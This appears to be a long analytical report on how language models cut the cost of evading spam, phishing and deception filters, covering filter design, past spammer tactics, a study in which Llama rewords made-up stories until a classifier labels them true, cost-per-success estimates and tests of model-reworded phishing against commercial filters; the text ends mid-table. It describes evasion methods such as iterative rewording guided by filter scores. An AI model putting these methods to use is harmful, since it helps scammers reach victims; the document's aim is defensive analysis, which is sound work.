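# How language models lower the cost of evading spam, moderation, fraud and malware filters

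## How automated filters work and why they assumed human adversaries

Automated filters are programs that let through or block messages, posts, accounts, payments or files. Email providers use them against spam and phishing (messages that impersonate a trusted party to steal passwords or money), social platforms against hate speech and propaganda, banks and shops against fraud, and antivirus companies against malware (malicious software). The filters' designers assumed human adversaries who wrote each message, opened each account and altered each program themselves, or paid someone else to. A language model, an AI system that produces and rewrites text or code on request, can now do much of that work. How much this helps an evader depends on which part of a filter the rewriting affects. Researchers worked out many of the basic ideas on spam, which has the longest published record.

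### The parts of a filter

The simplest part is the signature, a stored pattern by which a filter recognises an item it has seen before. It may be a fingerprint computed from a file or image, a web address, or a run of fixed phrases with gaps between them. *Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* (Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, 2007) describes how providers collect known spam, for example from trap accounts that should receive no legitimate mail, and match new messages against it. A precise signature rarely blocks the wrong thing, but it can't stop an item that nobody has recorded yet, so speed matters. *Botnet Judo* (Pitsillidis, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) cites a study of one botnet, a network of hijacked computers that sends spam, in which the advertised web domains appeared on a blocklist an average of 18 minutes later.

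To deal with new items, filters use a classifier, a program that scores an item for how likely it is to belong to a class, such as spam. People label examples of spam and of legitimate mail, and a training algorithm works out from the labels how much each feature should count. In naive Bayes, the usual method of the early 2000s, the features are mostly words and the score is a sum:

score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(wordᵢ | spam) / P(wordᵢ | legitimate)]

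The first term in the score reflects how common spam is overall. Each word then raises the score if it is more frequent in spam and lowers it if it is more frequent in legitimate mail. The method is called "naive" because it treats words as independent. Its main weakness turned out to be that, because the score is a single sum, enough words typical of legitimate mail can cancel out the words typical of spam.

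Classifiers also become less accurate as their training data ages. Microsoft trained its first filter on email that 20 people had received and labelled, then did not update the filter for many months. By 2007, Goodman and colleagues report, its Hotmail service was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message, because filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail even a few weeks old.

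A filter blocks or flags an item when its score exceeds a threshold that someone has chosen. Raising the threshold reduces false positives, which are legitimate items that the filter blocks, but increases misses, which are harmful items that it lets through. Email operators have mostly set the threshold high. Fawcett (2004), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, mentions an early filter that blocked a message only when the estimated probability of spam passed 0.999. He explains that a miss is a slight irritation, while a false positive may destroy an important message without a trace. Users who suspect this start checking the spam folder by hand, which defeats the purpose of the filter.

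Wording and code structure are content signals, meaning evidence taken from the item itself. Filters also use non-content signals, such as the sender's address and identity, account history, payment details and behaviour. Spam researchers turned to these partly because there seemed to be too many ways to disguise content. Non-content signals can be faked too. Goodman and colleagues found a botnet operator renting out hijacked computers for $3 a month each, and Pitsillidis and colleagues found that about 16% of the messages classified as spam at one busy mail server in 2009 had come from mail servers with a good reputation.

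Creating fake accounts costs money, and defenders can raise the price. *Dirty Jobs* (Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues, 2011) studied the market for this kind of work on Freelancer.com. Bids were under a cent for a basic Hotmail account, but $3 to $6 for an account on the classified-advertising site Craigslist, which required a working phone number in the sections that spammers wanted.

The last part is human review, in which users report what got through, volunteers label samples, and moderators or fraud analysts look at cases the classifier cannot settle. People are slow and expensive, so they see only a small fraction of the traffic, and their labels contain errors. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) attributed part of the high false positive rate in their Hotmail data to users who had mislabelled messages or disagreed about what spam is.

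The parts work better together than any of them does alone. If a spammer finds a message that beats the classifier and sends it to millions of people, signature matching catches the copies. To get past both, the spammer has to vary the copies while making sure each one still beats the classifier.

### What a small loss of accuracy costs

Suppose a filter screens a million messages, of which 10,000 are harmful. It catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the other 990,000. Evaders then adapt, and the catch rate falls to 90%. The operator can accept the lower catch rate or lower the blocking threshold to restore it to 99%, which in this example raises the false positive rate to 1%.

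| Situation | Harmful messages missed | Legitimate messages blocked | Legitimate share of everything blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before evaders adapt | 100 | 990 | 9% |
| After they adapt, same threshold | 1,000 | 990 | 10% |
| After they adapt, lower threshold | 100 | 9,900 | 50% |

A drop in the detection rate from 99% to 90% multiplies the misses by ten. Restoring the rate by adjusting only the threshold is worse in some ways, because half of what the filter then blocks is legitimate. The filter also makes 10,000 errors in total, as many as if it had blocked nothing, and in both cases it is 99% accurate. This illustrates why Fawcett calls plain accuracy a misleading way to judge a spam filter.

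In the example, lowering the threshold stops 900 more harmful messages but blocks 8,910 more legitimate ones, or 9.9 for each extra harmful message stopped. This is worthwhile only if a miss does more than 9.9 times as much damage as a false positive. That could well be true of malware, but spam researchers have generally assumed that a false positive is 10, 100 or even 1,000 times as harmful as a miss.

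Whether a lower threshold is worthwhile also depends on how much of the traffic is harmful. Goodman and colleagues put spam at up to 80% of all email in 2007. With that share and the same error rates, the lower threshold would stop 72,000 more spam messages and block only 1,800 more legitimate ones, which looks like a much better tradeoff. Where abuse is rare, as it is in most people's posts and payments, operators are much less able to counter evasion by being stricter.

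### How spammers adapted before language models

Obfuscation means changing how an item looks to a filter while keeping what it does or says. *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (Wittel and Wu, 2004) uses the word more narrowly, for encoding tricks and swapped letters, but this definition also covers rewriting a whole message.

Early spammers made little effort to disguise their messages. They used subject lines like "MAKE MONEY FAST!", and filters matched the phrases. Spammers then began to misspell suspicious words or break them up with punctuation. Filter designers responded by stripping out the punctuation and counting it as further evidence of spam. Spammers then padded their messages with ordinary words to lower the spam score a classifier would give them.

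Spammers adapted their methods according to what worked. In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail used a way of disguising single letters. Legitimate mail almost never contained it, so it was easy to spot, and its share fell to zero within a year once filters looked for it. Over the same period, the share using a harder-to-detect trick for splitting words rose from 7% to 15%. Spammers then began hiding text inside pictures, which Biggio and Roli (2017) date to 2005 in *Wild Patterns*, a history of research on attacks against classifiers. Defenders stored signatures of known pictures and used software to read the text in them, and spammers added random visual noise to defeat both.

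Lowd and Meek measured how well padding worked. They trained two kinds of classifier on half a million labelled Hotmail messages and asked how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. The number depended on feedback, meaning whatever an evader learns from a filter's responses, which can range from a full score to silence. An evader with no feedback needed up to 150 well-chosen words, while one who could send test messages to see what got through needed only 30. Words picked at random from a dictionary made the mail look more like spam, apparently because so many spammers had already tried them. Frequent retraining helped the filters.

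Padding that fooled one spam filter could fail against another. When Wittel and Wu added common English words to a single short spam message, one filter classified every version with 200 or more added words as legitimate, while another caught every version. This variety among filters gave some protection, because a spammer had to work out which filter each target used.

The first formal treatment of all this came from Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*. Earlier methods assumed that the data would stay the same whatever the classifier did. Dalvi and colleagues described a game between two players instead. The evader can change any feature of a message, and each change has a cost. For a message x that the filter would block, the evader looks for the cheapest altered version x′ that would pass, and sends it only if

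cost of changing x into x′ < gain from getting a blocked message through

An evader won't disguise a message if even the cheapest disguise costs more than the message would earn. A filter designer who knows this can estimate, for each innocent-looking message, how likely it is that some cheaply altered spam message would have ended up looking like it.

They tried it on 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages, with the gain set at 20 and each changed word costing 1, so that the evader could afford up to 20 changes. With false positives weighted at ten times a miss, the results were:

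| Evader's move | Misses, ordinary filter | Misses, filter that expects the evader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not tested |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Swapping words for synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words got every spam message past the ordinary filter. The filter designed to anticipate evasion completely undid the damage, with no false positives. Synonyms were less effective at first but harder to counter, and the improved filter still missed 164 messages, well above the 94 missed at the start. Added words give a filter something extra to detect, which rewording may not. These results come from one small dataset, and Dalvi and colleagues assumed that both sides fully knew each other's costs, which nobody does in practice. They also ran the game with added words for many rounds, and it never settled. The filter began to treat words that had worked as signs of spam, spammers dropped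 them, the filter stopped penalizing them, and the cycle repeated.

Researchers kept studying these tactics for two decades. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) still covers word addition, word substitution and obfuscation, and includes attacks in which adding one word noticeably lowers a filter's accuracy.

### Two assumptions about the adversary

Much of this work assumed that each new variant takes human labour. In the game above, labour is a large part of the cost of changing a message. Wittel and Wu expected spammers to adopt a new method only if the gain seemed worth the effort. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) makes the same assumption in arguing for a padding-proof classifier. Spam would continue, but spammers would have to put more effort into writing something really new.

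This was never quite true, because spammers had already automated much of their work. From about 2004 they sent most large campaigns through botnets that filled in templates with random phrases from prepared lists. But the resulting messages varied only superficially. Pitsillidis and colleagues ran captured spam programs in a sealed environment, collected the output and used software to infer the template. The software needed about 1,000 messages, which a single busy machine could send in minutes. In a test on four botnets, the resulting signatures usually missed less than 1% of later spam and blocked no legitimate mail. Spammers could make copies at no cost, but a person still had to write each new template.

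Writing of that sort had a market price. Motoyama and colleagues sorted about 842,000 jobs posted on Freelancer.com over seven years. The largest abuse-related group, about 73,000 jobs, was for writing articles and blog posts to raise websites in search rankings. A 500-word article cost about $3. Solving a thousand CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles meant to keep automated programs out, cost $1. The labour was cheap, but buyers paid for each new article, so a thousand different ones would have cost about $3,000.

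The other assumption is that poor or repeated wording reveals abuse. Wittel and Wu saw this as a major advantage for defenders because most of what evasion adds to a message, such as odd spellings or strings of unrelated words, rarely appears in legitimate mail. Pitsillidis and colleagues argued that scrambling spam text further would beat their system but also put off customers, since a sales pitch has to be "roughly grammatical" to sell anything.

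There were already signs that new wording could get spam past filters. Pitsillidis and colleagues trained a standard Bayesian filter on over a thousand recent spam messages and tested it on 5,180 messages from a botnet called Waledac. It gave 96% of them a spam score of zero because they contained none of the words it had learned from. A commercial filter used web addresses to catch all the Waledac spam it was given, but it recognised only 7.5% of the spam from another botnet, which advertised medicines in German and routed its links through Google. Someone still had to write these messages, but Wittel and Wu had suggested in 2004 that language generation might one day produce text that looked less suspicious to filters, and left this for later research.

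### Fooling a filter and persuading a person

An evasion rate is the share of harmful items that pass a filter after someone has changed them. A click rate is the share of people who follow the link in a message they received. Many widely quoted figures about AI-written phishing are click rates, which measure persuasion. They cover only messages that have already arrived, so they don't measure how often such messages get past filters.

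The harm depends on both, roughly as a product:

people who act = messages sent × share that passes the filter × share of delivered messages that work

In a hypothetical campaign of 10,000 messages, if 1% pass the filter and 5% of those get a click, five people click. Doubling the click rate to 10% raises that to ten people. If the click rate stays at 5% but the filter lets through 10% of messages, fifty people click, even though the writing is no better.

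Heavy misspelling may get a message past a filter but also put off the reader. Some senders may even prefer to put most readers off. Herley (2012), in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*, points out that fraudsters have their own false positives, people who take up their time and never pay. An implausible story discourages everyone except the most gullible, who are the ones worth the effort. Clumsy wording may therefore be deliberate, since a more convincing message isn't always more profitable.

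Evasion rates also need careful reading, because they can vary widely with the test setup. *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails* (Josten and Weis, 2024) was an early test with a language model. It used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to reword spam from a public collection about twenty years old, then ran the results through SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter. With most of the technical headers removed, leaving the filter little except the text to examine, 73.7% of 137 reworded messages passed. With the original headers in place, 9.4% of 1,135 passed. Replacing individual words using a prepared list never got more than 0.4% through.

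The 73.7% covers only messages that the filter had caught before the rewording, and without the headers it was already missing 91% of the spam. Josten and Weis checked that the reworded text still carried its message by computing how similar it was to the original. The average was about 0.8, where 1 means the same meaning. No one received these emails, so the experiment did not test whether a reader would have clicked.

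## What a language model changes in the cost of rewording

Josten and Weis found that a language model could reword spam to get it past a filter, but they did not compare it with people doing the same task by hand. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, gave people and a language model the same instructions and tested them against the same classifier. The classifier labeled short personal stories as true or made up rather than detecting spam, and the task was to reword a story until its label flipped.

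### People and a model at the same task

The stories came from Hippocorpus, a public collection in which some people described a memorable event in their lives and others invented a story from a summary of someone else's. Pfründer and colleagues trained the classifier on 4,542 of these stories, shortened to about 500 characters, and it correctly labelled 78% of another 505. For the rewording, they kept only the 262 test stories that the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence, so that a tiny edit to a borderline story couldn't count as a success.

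In the experiment, 330 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, each reworded one story. Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta that anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, also reworded 330 stories. Each new version had to keep the meaning, use natural and grammatical English, and stay within 20 words of the original length. Both the people and the model had up to ten tries per story. After each try they received the classifier's label and confidence, along with the results of all earlier tries, and they stopped once the label flipped.

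The team preregistered the study, filing its hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. They expected both people and the model to reduce the classifier's accuracy to chance, and people to need fewer tries, but neither prediction held.

Before comparing results, the team dropped 37 people who had failed attention checks and 52 of the model's sequences in which at least one rewrite was too short. To check that the meaning had survived, they had a separate group of 349 raters judge how realistically each text followed from a three-sentence summary of the original story. As a group, the people's rewrites did worse than the originals, so the team discarded the 70 with the lowest ratings. The model's rewrites did no worse, and the team kept them all. That left 501 sequences, 223 by people and 278 by the model.

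This check is fairly loose, since a rewrite can lose a detail that the summary never mentioned. For example, a scam message that lost its payment instructions would be useless to the scammer but might still pass.

| | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up stories that passed as true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| True stories that passed as made up | 52.2% | 4.2% |
| Average tries to reach the best result, made-up stories | 4.2 | 2.4 |
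| Average tries to reach the best result, true stories | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| Classifier's accuracy afterwards | 48% | 46% |
| Classifier's AUC afterwards | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The model was much better than people at making lies pass as truth, and people needed 76% more tries to get their best result. But the model almost completely failed in the other direction, where people succeeded about half the time. (The difference in tries on the true stories was small enough to be chance.)

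The two accuracy figures are nearly the same because accuracy averages over true and made-up stories. The classifier had labelled all these stories correctly before the rewording. It then mislabelled about half of each kind when people reworded them, but nearly all the made-up stories and hardly any of the true ones when the model did.

AUC, a different measure, is the probability that a randomly chosen true story gets a higher truth score than a randomly chosen made-up one, so guessing scores 0.5. The classifier had scored 0.86 on its full test set. People lowered the AUC more than the language model did, so it is hard to say that the model is simply the better attacker.

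The first row of the table matters most for evading filters, because a spammer wants harmful text to look legitimate and rarely wants the reverse. The AUC of 0.77 means that true stories still tended to score higher than reworded lies, so a stricter threshold would catch some of those lies again. But the model stopped rewording as soon as the label flipped, and against a stricter threshold it could have used its remaining tries to continue.

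### Why the model succeeded in only one direction

Pfründer and colleagues compared the texts before and after rewording on 30 features of language, most of them taken from psychological theories of lying. According to one of these theories, accounts of real events contain more sensory and contextual detail than invented ones, and fewer signs of the writer thinking things through. People's rewrites fitted this theory. They strengthened the signs of real memory when trying to sound truthful and weakened them when trying to sound deceptive. The model strengthened them in both cases. Most of this analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the success rates.

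The paper calls this the model's "truth default" and suggests that training may cause it. Developers train models to be helpful and honest, and in practice honesty mostly means getting facts right. A model trained this way might learn that deception means false content, without learning how a deceptive account tends to read. This explanation is plausible, but the paper did not test it, which would have required comparing Llama with a version without this training.

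They explain the model's success with lies through truth-default theory, which holds that people believe what they are told unless something makes them suspicious. A classifier that has learned the signs of deception may similarly label a text true when those signs are missing. A lie would then pass once the signs were removed, and rewriting a whole text can remove many of them at once. The model generally changed the texts more than people did. Spam filters have a similar weakness, which is why unfamiliar wording got the Waledac botnet's spam past a Bayesian filter.

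If this is right, rewording should help a text evade a filter even when that isn't the aim. Pfründer and colleagues tested this by having Llama paraphrase the stories once each, without telling it anything about lies or classifiers. After this, 35.4% of the made-up stories passed as true. When they told Llama the goal, 53.8% passed on the first try, and 90.6% passed when it had up to ten tries and got a score after each. Some of the 35.4% is probably a statistical artefact, because the team had picked stories with extreme scores, and extreme scores tend to become less extreme after any change. That can't explain the further 18 percentage points gained by telling Llama the goal.

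Rewording leaves traces. Two simple classifiers could tell original stories from reworded ones about 80% of the time, in a set that mixed rewrites by people and by the model. A filter could in principle treat such traces as suspicious, as filters once did with odd punctuation. But many honest people use language models to tidy up their writing, so this would risk many false positives.

### Earlier automated attackers needed far more tries

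Five years earlier, people had been more efficient than automated attackers. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, asked 43 people to alter film reviews so that a classifier would mistake a negative review for a positive one, or the reverse. The participants could only replace single words, and they saw the classifier's response after each change. Four automated attackers searched for word replacements in the same 170 reviews.

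People succeeded on 48.8% of the reviews, and the programs succeeded on 38% to 100%. People queried the classifier an average of 10.9 times in their successful attempts, while the programs needed from 293 to about 141,000 queries. Against a real filter, sending hundreds of test messages for each success would take time and might well attract attention.

People were more efficient, but only 58% of their successful rewrites still expressed the original opinion, compared with 82% to 93% of the programs'. Mozes and colleagues also warn that comparing the number of queries may mislead, because nobody can ask a person to make thousands of attempts at one review. Even so, Pfründer and colleagues reasonably expected people to be more efficient again in 2026.

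Llama's average of 2.4 tries on made-up stories isn't strictly comparable with these figures, because it was tested against a different classifier and could rewrite everything. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the number of tries is no longer much of an obstacle for automated attackers, at least when they can see a score.

### The cost of one success

Putting a price on both labour and computing makes it possible to compare them:

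cost per success = (c + a) / p

Here c is the cost of labour or computing for one rewriting sequence, a is the cost of the account or sender identity it uses up, and p is its chance of success. If p is 0.5, the evader pays for two sequences on average to get one success, so the total is divided by p.

Participants took a median of 26.21 minutes and earned £9 an hour, so *c* was about £3.93. For made-up stories, *p* was 0.527, so each success cost £7.46, leaving out *a* for now.

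For the model, c depends on the price of tokens, the words and pieces of words that providers charge for. OpenRouter, the service through which Pfründer and colleagues ran Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, lists the model at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.32 per million output tokens (*Meta: Llama 3.3 70B Instruct*). GPT-6 Luna, a newer small model that OpenAI released in September, costs about the same, at $0.10 and $0.50 (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*).

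Suppose a sequence takes five calls to the model, each with 1,500 input tokens and 200 output tokens. That is more calls than sequences on a made-up story needed on average. The total cost is between $0.001 and $0.0013 at either set of prices, or roughly a tenth of a penny (£0.001). Dividing that by 0.906 gives £0.0011 per success, nearly 7,000 times less than for people.

That comparison assumes that sending the text costs nothing. The next table adds some illustrative values of a:

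| Cost of the identity (a) | Cost per success, people | Cost per success, model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | £7.46 | £0.0011 | about 6,800 |
| £0.01 | £7.48 | £0.012 | about 620 |
| £0.50 | £8.41 | £0.55 | 15 |
| £5 | £16.95 | £5.52 | 3.1 |
| £50 | £102.34 | £55.19 | 1.9 |

If an identity costs 50p, the model's advantage shrinks from thousands-fold to about fifteen-fold. As the identity cost, a, rises further, the ratio approaches 1.7, the model's success rate divided by people's. By then the cost of writing hardly matters, and the model's remaining advantage is that it wastes fewer accounts.

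Once a language model makes rewording nearly free, most of the cost of evading a filter comes from other things. If an identity costs 50p, it makes up 99.8% of what the model's user spends. Making the model free would save that user a tenth of a penny per success, while raising the price of an identity to £1 would almost double the total cost. Defenders can therefore do more by making accounts, phone numbers and sending reputations expensive to get than by making text harder to write.

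Evaders still gain considerably. When a is 50p, the amount a message must earn to be worth disguising in Dalvi and colleagues' game falls from £8.41 to 55p. At these wages, a scam that earns £2 per delivered message is worth rewording only with a model. Identities can also cost very little. The basic Hotmail accounts in Motoyama and colleagues' study cost under a cent each, and at that price the model's advantage is several hundred-fold.

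The calculation leaves out or simplifies a good deal:

- The 26 minutes include reading the instructions and answering questions afterwards, and they cover both kinds of story. A practised writer would be faster. Cheaper labour also exists: at the $3 that Motoyama and colleagues found for a 500-word article, 120 words would cost about 72 cents. The model would still be cheaper by a factor of roughly a thousand before counting identities.
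- The success rates leave out the discarded sequences, although somebody would have paid for those too. If the same share of sequences was lost for both kinds of story, counting them as failures would lower p to about 0.36 for people and 0.76 for the model.
- Nobody checks the model's work. One minute of a person's time per text, at £9 an hour, would cost 15p, or 150 times as much as the computing. Setting up the system also takes skilled labour, which only becomes negligible per text when the volume is large.
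- Each sequence uses up one identity, however many tries it takes. If every failed or successful try used one up, the ratio at 50p would fall from fifteen to about nine.
- An identity may also last for many messages. If a 50p account sends 100 messages before the operator closes it, a is only half a penny per message and the ratio goes back above 1,000. How quickly an operator closes bad accounts therefore matters as much as what the accounts cost.

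The last of these seems to matter most in practice, because it can change the answer by a factor of nearly a hundred in the evader's favour.

### Falling model prices

Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score with an AI model has fallen about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Their study for the research group Epoch AI, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions, for example, cost about $0.30 a question in January 2025 and $0.0004 a question just under 18 months later.

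The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competition brings the price down. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a fall of 5-fold to 10-fold a year, and cites earlier work with figures from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and the level of performance. None of these figures measures the cost of rewording, and Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

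For rewording short texts, the model's exact price hardly matters any more. If it fell 13-fold next year, c would drop from £0.001 to less than £0.0001, but with a 50p identity a success would still cost 55p. Better models can't help much either, because even a 100% success rate would only lower that cost to 50p.

Falling prices matter more for longer tasks. Keeping up a conversation with a victim for weeks, or rewriting a large program, can take thousands of times as many tokens as rewording one paragraph, so computing may still be a significant part of the cost. For these tasks, a 13-fold fall in price could make an attack worth trying.

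### How far the figures apply to real filters

Llama 3.3 was the best of three open-weight models that Pfründer and colleagues tried. On made-up stories it lowered the classifier's confidence by 60 points on average, compared with 46 for Google's Gemma 4 and 35 for Alibaba's Qwen 3. The 90.6% is probably somewhat too high, because it was reported for the model chosen for performing best. Surprisingly, Llama 3.3, which came out in December 2024, beat the newer Gemma 4. Skill at this task evidently doesn't depend only on general ability, so today's strongest models, which the study didn't include, may or may not score higher.

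The people may not be typical either. They were paid volunteers with no particular experience of fooling classifiers, and a professional spammer might do better. But in Mozes and colleagues' word-swapping task, researchers who worked on language processing did slightly worse than the ordinary participants.

A bigger problem is that the classifier works poorly on texts unlike its training data. It was trained on one collection of stories, and when Pfründer and colleagues tested it on four other collections of truthful and deceptive texts, including fake reviews and court testimony, it was right only 51% to 59% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. It probably learned some quirks of its training data along with real signs of lying, and rewording may have erased only the quirks. Commercial filters are trained on far more varied data and also use signals other than the text, which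 rewording doesn't change. I expect them to be harder to fool, but an experiment with one academic classifier can't show by how much.

Participants also saw an exact confidence score after every try, whereas real filters rarely reveal so much, and a spammer often learns only that nobody replied. Lowd and Meek's padding experiment had already shown how much feedback helps a spammer. Pfründer and colleagues didn't run a version without scores, but the first tries give a rough estimate of p without them, since the model had received only the original story's score by then. That estimate is 0.538 instead of 0.906, so with an identity costing 50p, each success would cost 93p instead of 55p. On these figures, hiding the score would raise the evader's costs by about two-thirds, a modest gain for the defender.

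## Spam and phishing email

Pfründer and colleagues' results come from personal stories and an academic classifier, whereas the evidence on email is closer to practice. Researchers have sent machine-written phishing to commercial filters, estimated how much real spam comes from language models, and counted how many people click. These methods aren't interchangeable. A filter test gives an evasion rate only for the messages, accounts and filters tested. A count of machine-written spam shows that spammers use models, but not whether this helps them. Field experiments usually exempt their emails from filtering so that everybody receives them, in which case they measure only persuasion.

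### Tests on commercial filters

In *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* (2025), Opara, Modesti and Golightly had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write 63 phishing emails, which they sent to accounts at three large providers. Outlook let through 96% of them, Gmail 86% and Yahoo 10%. These figures are rough because the sample is small, and Gmail's true rate could be between about 75% and 92%, but chance can't explain the gap between Yahoo and the other two.

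The team also sent legitimate emails written by a language model. Outlook delivered all of them, but Yahoo marked 58% to 66% as spam, according to the team's summary for Teesside University. A provider that filtered out that much ordinary mail would lose users, so something about the test itself probably triggered Yahoo's filter, perhaps an unfamiliar sender or a run of similar messages. If so, the 90% figure for Yahoo is weak evidence that its filter recognises phishing.

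Opara and colleagues conclude that providers accept misses to keep false positives low. Outlook's results fit that conclusion, and one would expect it because spam researchers consider a false positive much more harmful than a miss. But the test can't show how much the language model contributed, because a careful person writing from the same account might have got just as many emails through.

The paper also proposes a classifier that uses 60 features of writing style, such as sentence complexity. It was right 96% of the time, but it could still block many legitimate emails. If it misjudged 4% of both harmful and legitimate messages, then in the earlier example of a million messages, 10,000 of them harmful, it would catch 9,600 harmful messages and wrongly block 39,600 legitimate ones. The classifier also relies on style, which is the easiest part of a message for a language model to change.

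An earlier test had a proper baseline. Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Next-Generation Phishing*, took phishing emails from two public collections and had GPT-4o reword them, first with a simple instruction and then with more guidance. They ran the originals and the rewrites through Gmail, SpamAssassin and Proofpoint, a commercial filter for organisations. The table gives the number of phishing emails that each filter missed:

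| Emails | Filter | Original | Reworded, simple instruction | Reworded, more guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 short phishing emails | Gmail | 11 | 41 | 117 |
| | Proofpoint | 8 | 46 | 95 |
| | SpamAssassin | 24 | 55 | 135 |
| 400 longer money scams | Gmail | 4 | 49 | 51 |
| | Proofpoint | 1 | 27 | 24 |
| | SpamAssassin | 4 | 43 | 60 |

Gmail's miss rate on the short emails rose more than tenfold, from 1.8% to 19.5%. Its accuracy fell only from 96.8% to 88.0%, because half of the test emails were legitimate and nobody had reworded those. The extra guidance mattered a lot for the short emails and much less for the money scams.

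All three filters still caught more than three-quarters of the rewrites, whereas Gmail let through 86% of the Teesside emails. One likely reason for the difference is that Afane and colleagues kept the original senders and requests, so the filters could use signals other than the wording. The filters' near-perfect scores on the originals may also overstate their accuracy, since developers could have trained them on the same public collections. Both tests used a 2024 model and only English emails.

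Afane and colleagues found that retraining recovered much of the lost accuracy. They trained three simple classifiers on a mixture of old phishing emails and machine-reworded versions, and accuracy on reworded emails rose by 10 to 13 percentage points, to 94.4% for the best classifier. This agrees with Lowd and Meek's 2005 finding on frequent retraining. The result doesn't show how well the gain would hold up against a model or style of instruction that the training data didn't cover.

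The closest to a repeat in 2026 is a side result in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), which mainly studied whether people click. A German university's commercial spam filter and threat management system flagged 1 of 3,949 phishing emails from the study.

The filter performed very badly, but the result is hard to interpret. A person had written some of the emails, and Czybik and colleagues attribute the result to the emails' resemblance to normal correspondence, "whether produced manually or by LLMs" (large language models). Without the same filter's catch rate for ordinary phishing, it is impossible to tell how much worse it did because of the models. The links may also have helped the emails get through, because they led to a training platform that presumably had no record of abuse. Czybik and colleagues point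 out that the campaign reused sender names, so the filter could have caught it once somebody had noticed the pattern.

### How much real spam comes from a model

Wei Hao and colleagues at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda studied hundreds of thousands of unwanted and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that language models were writing about 51% of spam by April 2025, but only 14% of business email compromise emails, in which the sender typically asks a senior employee, such as the finance chief, to transfer money.

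Spam isn't labeled as human-written or machine-written, so the team trained detectors to estimate which each email was and ran them on the whole collection. To measure how often the detectors mistook human writing for AI text, they used the emails from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. People had almost certainly written those, so any that a detector flagged were false positives. The team also generated emails with language models to see how many the detectors would catch.

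The logic is easier to see as a formula. If *s* is the true share of machine-written emails, a detector will flag the share

f = s × (share of machine-written emails it catches) + (1 − s) × (share of human-written emails it wrongly flags)

If a detector wrongly flags almost nothing, the second term is nearly zero and *f* can only underestimate the true share. The team therefore used its most precise detector and treated 51% as a minimum. For example, if that detector caught 80% of machine-written emails, the true share would be 64%.

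This estimate assumes that people still write spam as they did in 2022. If they have picked up habits from the machine-written text they now read every day, the false positive rate has risen and the estimate is too high. Detectors also can't easily distinguish an email that a model made up from one that a person wrote and a model tidied up. Other estimates differ widely. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on machine-written phishing, quotes a figure from KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, of 82% of phishing emails.

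The machine-written emails were more formal than the others and had fewer grammatical mistakes, but were no more urgent in tone. Some looked like reworded versions of one another. Barracuda compares this to marketers trying out several versions of an advertisement, and suggests that the senders were testing which wording got past filters and which drew more clicks. The motive can't be determined from the emails alone. In TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, Hao said attackers mainly used AI to evade spam filters and reduce errors. In Wang's *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (2025), Hao emphasized better writing.

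Whatever the motive, full rewording makes signature matching harder, because it leaves less of a template to find than botnet spam did.

Cost may explain why language models write a smaller share of business email compromise than of spam. A fraudster who writes to a few finance chiefs, hoping for one large transfer, saves little by automating the writing compared with someone who sends a million advertisements. Alternatively, models may write more of the fraud emails than it appears, because Barracuda's filters miss them.

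That second possibility points to the study's main weakness as evidence about evasion, which is that it covers only emails Barracuda had detected. The next table uses invented catch rates to show how little those emails reveal about the spam it missed. In every row, 51% of the caught spam is machine-written, and the filter catches 99% of the spam that people write.

| Share of machine-written spam that the filter catches | Machine-written share of the spam it misses |
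|---|---|
| 99.9% | 9% |
| 99% | 51% |
| 90% | 92% |

The figure would therefore be the same 51% whether language models let ten times as much spam through, made no difference, or made evasion harder. The study shows that spammers have adopted the models, but any conclusion about whether this helps them evade filters would be a guess. To measure that, a provider would need people to label a random sample of delivered mail, as Hotmail's volunteers were doing in 2007.

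Spammers' adoption of language models is still informative, since they presumably wouldn't keep using a tool that lost them money. But a model might pay for itself just by saving labour or improving a foreign sender's English. Wang reports that Asaf Cidon, one of the professors on the team, said there was no reason to panic yet.

### Whether people click

Czybik and colleagues tested phishing emails on 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig as part of the university's phishing training. Some employees got a generic email, either a password warning adapted from earlier training or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o. Others got an email that open-weight models had tailored to them using public information. A senior researcher wrote another 100 tailored emails by hand, spending up to seven minutes on each.

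| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
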